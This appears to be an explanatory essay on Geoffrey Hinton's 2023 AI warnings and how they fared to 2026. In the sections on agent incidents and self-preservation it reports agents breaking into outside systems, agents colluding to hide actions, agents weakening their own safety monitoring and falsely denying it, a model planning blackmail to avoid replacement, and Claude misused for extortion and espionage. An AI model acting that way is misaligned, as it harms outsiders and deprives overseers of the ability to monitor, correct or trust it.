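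Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told the BBC that people should not treat present and future risks as rivals, because work on some of today's problems would help with later ones. This is plausible for some problems. For example, a method for finding out why a network gave a particular answer could expose a biased loan decision today and a dangerous sub-goal later. But correcting the police records that a network learns from would do little to prevent an AI takeover, and where the work does not overlap, the two causes still compete for money and people.

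### From the White House to the extinction statement

Politicians in several countries discussed AI throughout May. On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House, and President Biden also met them. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged US senators to regulate AI at a hearing on 16 May. G7 leaders discussed AI at their summit, and the G7 set up a working group on it. In the week of 22 May, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of major AI companies to discuss what he called "guardrails".

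Hinton's resignation may not have prompted these government responses. The Associated Press mentioned the White House meeting as a sign that governments were listening, but it reported the invitations on 3 May, only two days after the Times story, and the White House had probably been planning to gather several chief executives for longer than that. European lawmakers had agreed on new proposals for AI companies by 1 May, when Reuters reported them. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter all came before Hinton's resignation, and any of them could have led to the same meetings. The BBC wrote that coverage of the existential threat had "snowballed since March 2023", when the pause letter came out.

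On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement. Its one sentence begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Hinton and Bengio first among the signatories. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic also signed, but no leader from Meta did.

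The extinction statement did not call for a pause in AI development, so Hinton's objection to the pause letter, that China would carry on, did not apply. It also set no limits and assigned no responsibilities, which helps explain how the heads of competing companies could all sign it. Hassabis signed while still working for Google, so by the end of May a senior employee could publicly endorse the most serious of Hinton's warnings without resigning.

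The BBC reran the video of its Hinton interview in its report on the statement. It also quoted Elizabeth Renieris of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, who worried more about biased automated decisions and about misinformation "fracturing reality". Sunak acknowledged that reports comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war would concern people, and said he wanted them "to be reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this". He did not mention Hinton in the remarks the BBC quoted.

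### News coverage and its effects

Counts of British news headlines about AI give little sign that Hinton's interviews set off a new wave of coverage in May 2023. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 headlines from between 1 January and 30 May 2023. They counted 38 in January, 133 in February, 127 in March, 178 in April and 195 in May. The May total was only about a tenth higher than April's, and the largest increase had come in February. Roe and Perkins classified 37 per cent of the headlines as "impending danger" and about 13 per cent as covering AI's positive capabilities.

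Ryazanov and colleagues studied news coverage from six months before ChatGPT's release to six months after it. They collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 heavily visited English-language news sites, including the BBC and CNN but not the Times, which has a paywall. They say in their abstract that media attention rose tenfold, but their counts show a rise of a little over sixfold, from an average of 132 articles a month to 842.

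Ryazanov and colleagues also found a change in tone. They used software to label the kind of situation described in each sentence about AI, and the share of labels for warnings tripled after ChatGPT came out. Two people then read 400 sentences about danger, half from before the release and half from after. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other's figures were similar. Sentences about vague threats roughly doubled, but much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses such as fraud. Hinton's interviews fall in the last month of the later period, so these averages cannot separate his effect from ChatGPT's, and the researchers do not claim to show what caused the change.

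In *Unraveling generative AI in BBC News*, Lao and You analysed 78 BBC articles found by searching for "generative AI". Their list includes articles from March and April 2023 but none from May to August, so it omits the BBC's report on the Hinton interview.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence of how reading about Hinton affects people, although their study used the Times story. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, they gave one group of Americans a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from that story, an overview of catastrophic AI risks from the Center for AI Safety, and an Anthropic report on experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail. The 97 people whose answers counted had passed a reading test that included a question about how Hinton consoled himself.

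After reading the packet, participants took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a real change in opinion than no change, but not the size of the change. The factor was 147,324 for the effect on society and about 37 for safety testing. The result for society is also easier to interpret, because participants answered the same question before and after reading, while the questions about testing were different each time. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, which was Hinton's chief worry. Since everyone read all three texts, it is impossible to tell how much of the change was due to the Times story.

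Changing people's opinions briefly is also easier than getting them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns focused on extinction have not produced sustained public pressure for regulation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

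## How the interview's claims have held up, 2023 to 2026

### Reasoning and "soon"

Hinton told the BBC that GPT-4 could do simple reasoning, though not as well as a person, and that he expected it to improve "quite fast". AI reasoning has since improved quickly. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49 of them, for under $3 each on average. Several of its correct answers had looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors.

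AI systems have also solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is, roughly, whether a certain kind of transformation of an infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of that space within itself. Claude's counterexample proves that it need not. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026) that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025.

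Hinton also said that chatbots might soon be more intelligent than people. Whether that has happened depends on the test. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) uses real paid freelance projects to measure how often an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, produces work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 at its high-effort setting, and about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, the model that had got nearly all the physics right. Unlike a physics calculation, which has a clear question and an answer that someone can check, a freelance project often requires working out what the client wants, and one careless file can spoil otherwise good work.

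The best agent still fell short of a professional on more than half of the projects, three and a half years after Hinton said "soon". He gave no date, which makes the forecast hard to fault, but the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent took only 13 months. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Nolan (2025) reports that Hinton thought AI had developed even faster than he originally expected, and gave agents as an example.

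Hinton now does research with a chatbot. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast interview from 6 October, describes how he took GPT a half-formed idea about the wake-sleep algorithm, a method of training neural networks he had studied 30 years earlier. The model found a problem with the idea, proposed an experiment and ran it on a small dataset, then a larger one. The results came back in minutes, while a graduate student might have needed a week. Hinton still chose which old idea to revisit and judged whether the results meant anything. He also thought plumbing would remain a good job for another decade or so, because physical work in unfamiliar spaces is much harder for AI than language or code.

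In 2023 Hinton extrapolated from recent progress without saying why it should continue. In September 2026 he joined Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic in signing a paper that discusses a possible reason. If AI systems did more and more of the work of building their successors, each generation could speed up the next. According to Huxiu, the paper calls the evidence preliminary and lists things that could slow the process, including shortages of computing power and data and the time training takes.

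### Sub-goals and the agent incidents of 2026

Hinton's nightmare scenario in the BBC interview began with Vladimir Putin. When the Atlantic interviewed him on 24 September 2026, Putin was still his example of a bad actor, but now as someone who might give an AI system evil goals. The system could also come up with harmful sub-goals without a bad actor. Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that Hinton imagined an AI system told to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they would have a better world to live in, and that they probably didn't mean for it to get rid of them.

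In this example more intelligence makes the system safer, which seems to contradict the rest of Hinton's argument. But he went on to say that a system much smarter than people would often take control from them anyway, "because that's the way to get stuff done". The system in the example misunderstands its instructions, but a smarter one may understand them perfectly and still find that people are obstructing its goal. Whether it overrides them depends on how much it cares about them, and Hinton said that the main concern of present systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

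Several laboratories disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into outside systems while working on assigned tasks. The best-known case is from July, when hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been told to work out how to exploit a software flaw. Hinton noted that they also worked out how to collaborate, and conspired to hide what they were doing from the researchers. In October he told the Guardian that rogue agents communicating among themselves had sounded like science fiction only a few years before, but now "it's all happened" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

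Anthropic published its own account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in September 2026. In four cases, Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done in the four cases.

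These incidents are good evidence for part of Hinton's argument, that an agent can pursue an assigned goal by means that harm outsiders and that nobody approved. They are much weaker evidence that AI systems have a lasting drive for power. Access to another company's server is a kind of power, but the agents used it to do their task. Agents with a lasting drive for power would keep collecting access after the task no longer needed it, or would collect it whatever the task was.

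Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October come closer to what Hinton had in mind. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. Less monitoring would help with almost any goal, just as a higher spending limit would. OpenAI suggested that the agents' actions might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

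Hinton often cites an experiment on self-preservation. He told One Decision in 2025 that a model had read an engineer's emails, learned that the engineer was having an affair and was about to replace it, and planned to blackmail him. Researchers had invented the engineer and the emails. The experiment shows that a model can make staying switched on a sub-goal in a scenario that encourages it, but it cannot show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

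In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If limited ability is the main protection, that protection weakens as the models improve. This is fairly close to what Hinton told the BBC, since he was also worried about what would happen once the systems were cleverer.

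Hinton doesn't expect an off switch to replace that protection. In September 2026 he told CNN that a "kill switch" would not hold up in the long run, as The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026) reports. In 2023 his main reason was that a clever system would talk people out of using the switch. He also told One Decision that AI might interfere with the switch itself, because by then it would be in charge of things like allocating jobs to data centres. That sounds less far-fetched now that OpenAI's agents have weakened their own monitoring.

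Hinton now puts the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, a figure that does not appear in the BBC's written report. Sources differ on what it refers to. In CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, from spring 2025, it is the risk that AI eventually takes control. Constantin gives it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades, a narrower and much worse outcome.

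Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that the estimate was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. The second claim is false, at least for what Hinton told the BBC about reasoning. The first is harder to rebut, and Hinton's reply did not give a basis for the number. He said that nobody would get on a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, which is a strong reason to take a risk of that size seriously.

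### Bad actors

Hinton's more ordinary worry, that people would use AI to do harm, has come true. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. The criminal also used Claude to help decide which data to take and how much to demand.

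Three months later, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described an attack on about 30 organisations by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm, and split the operation into steps that each looked harmless. They broke into a few of their targets. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making only a few decisions. Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers, sometimes claiming to have found login details that didn't work.

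In both cases a bad actor gave an AI system a goal and let it choose many of the intermediate steps, much as Putin does in the BBC example. But those steps served the attackers' goals, and Anthropic did not report that Claude pursued goals of its own. These cases therefore support Hinton's fear of misuse but add little evidence for his fear of losing control.

Armed robots have also come closer to reality. Gordon (2026), in *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*, writes that armies are deploying and testing AI-guided drones in real wars. Hinton told One Decision that swarms of drones would soon decide whom to kill because people would be too slow to take part, and that nobody was going to prevent it. He hoped countries would agree to limits after seeing the results, as they did with chemical weapons after the First World War. A drone that picks its own target is frightening, but it still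 carries out an attack that somebody ordered.

### Stopping, slowing down and China

Hinton told the BBC that developers should not stop working on AI, because it would do more good than harm in the short term and because China would take the lead if Americans stopped. He has continued to say that AI has benefits. He told The New Yorker that it was "not unreasonable" to wish that AI would go away, "but it's not going to happen". In July 2025 he told One Decision that he saw no chance of stopping its development. He thought nuclear disarmament was a poor model, because nuclear weapons are only good for blowing things up, while AI has many good uses. He also thought AI development would be much harder to monitor, because countries would have to open their servers to one another and would refuse.

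Hinton signed the Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025, which calls for a ban on building AI that far surpasses human abilities. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) and a newsletter from the organiser, the Future of Life Institute, name him as a signatory.

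A ban on superintelligence would still allow developers to improve medical scans and flood forecasts, so Hinton could sign the new statement without giving up his view of AI's benefits. But his objection about servers applies to secret work on superintelligence as much as to any other AI. In 2023 he had also said that the same organisation's letter calling for a six-month pause did not ask for a sensible thing, and the ban in the new statement has no end date.

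By September 2026 some of the companies were asking to slow down too. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to catch up* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, argued that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI and SpaceX backed the call. Hinton gave the plan an A and Amodei's courage in proposing it an A+, according to Huxiu. However, he told the Atlantic that a slowdown by the companies was better than nothing but not good enough, and that the government needed independent evaluators to test the models.

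He had made his case to senators of both parties on 16 September, at a private briefing that Senator Bernie Sanders convened. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the other speakers as Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He said the senators responded best to a comparison with medicines, which a company has to show are safe before it can sell them. He left slightly more hopeful, but knew that senators who attend a briefing on AI risk are the ones who already worry about it.

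Hinton likes to say that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. The comparison suits rules about what companies may build, but it doesn't fit well with a ban on superintelligence or with the call to slow its development, which ZN.UA reported that same month in *Аварійний вимикач не спрацює, треба, щоб ШІ «любив нас більше за себе»*.

He has also become more willing to talk about policy. In 2023 he told the BBC that he was an expert on the science and left the rest to governments. By 2025 he wanted companies to spend about a third of their computing power on safety research. The Daily Beast's *‘Godfather of AI’ Sounds Alarm on Trump’s ‘Crazy’ Tech Strategy* reports that at 78 he told CNN the least the government could do was make companies test chatbots properly before releasing them. In October 2026 he joined about 400 scientists in calling for a global organisation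 to write rules for confining AI models that can hack, and to keep a register of every failure to confine them.

In November Hinton told the Guardian that it might take a serious incident before governments regulated AI properly. Later that month he spoke to Channel 4 News about China. Kennedy writes in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026) that Hinton was not convinced by Anthropic's argument for carrying on in case China gets there first. Hinton asked whether it was better to join the most careful company and hope that it won, or to "just try and slow everything down anyway". Kennedy placed him firmly among those who favour slowing down.

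Hinton has changed his mind about whether a slowdown is worth asking for. In 2023 he used China to explain why a pause was hopeless, but by late 2026 he no longer thought that competition with China settled the matter. This does not strictly contradict what he told the BBC, since a person can believe that China would gain a lead and still think this a bad reason to race. He still thinks that nobody can or should stop AI as a whole.

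### Google and regret

Within days of the BBC interview, Hinton qualified his praise of Google as "very responsible". Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that Google was behaving "as responsibly as you could expect" in a capitalist system. He explained that the company had a legal duty to its shareholders, which is very different from trying to do the best for everyone.

In early 2025 Google changed its AI policy in a way that could allow military weapons, breaking an earlier promise, TechSpot reported. Hinton was disappointed. He also complained to CBS News that the big companies were lobbying for less regulation when there was hardly any. Jucan (2026), in *Unul din „nașii AI”*, reports him as saying that Russia's war against Ukraine has since changed his view of military AI. That weakens the case against the new policy, but Hinton could want Ukraine to have better drones and still object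 to Google breaking its promise.

Hinton has become blunter about why he left. He told One Decision that the story of the honest scientist who had to leave Google to tell the truth is "a great story and it's a myth", and that the real reason was his age. His boss had offered to let him stay, work on safety and say what he liked, but he expected to censor himself if he did. He said his wish to speak out affected only the exact timing, because he wanted to talk about the risks at a particular meeting. He evidently still thinks well of some former colleagues. Asked in October 2026 which leader at the AI companies he trusted most, he named Jeff Dean, who had responded to him on Google's behalf in the BBC report, rather than any of the chief executives.

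The BBC wrote in 2023 that Hinton regretted his work. That October he told CBS's 60 Minutes that he had no regrets, because of the technology's potential, according to the University of Toronto's *Humanity is at a ‘turning point’ with AI*. When One Decision asked him in 2025 which decision he most regretted, he said he should have realised the dangers much sooner and wished he had thought about safety earlier. But he still counted his decision to study how networks learn as the best he ever made.

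By November 2026, Hinton was expressing more doubt about how AI would turn out than he had to the BBC. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’* reports that he told the Guardian people might have been better off never developing AI, though he thought there was still time to act.
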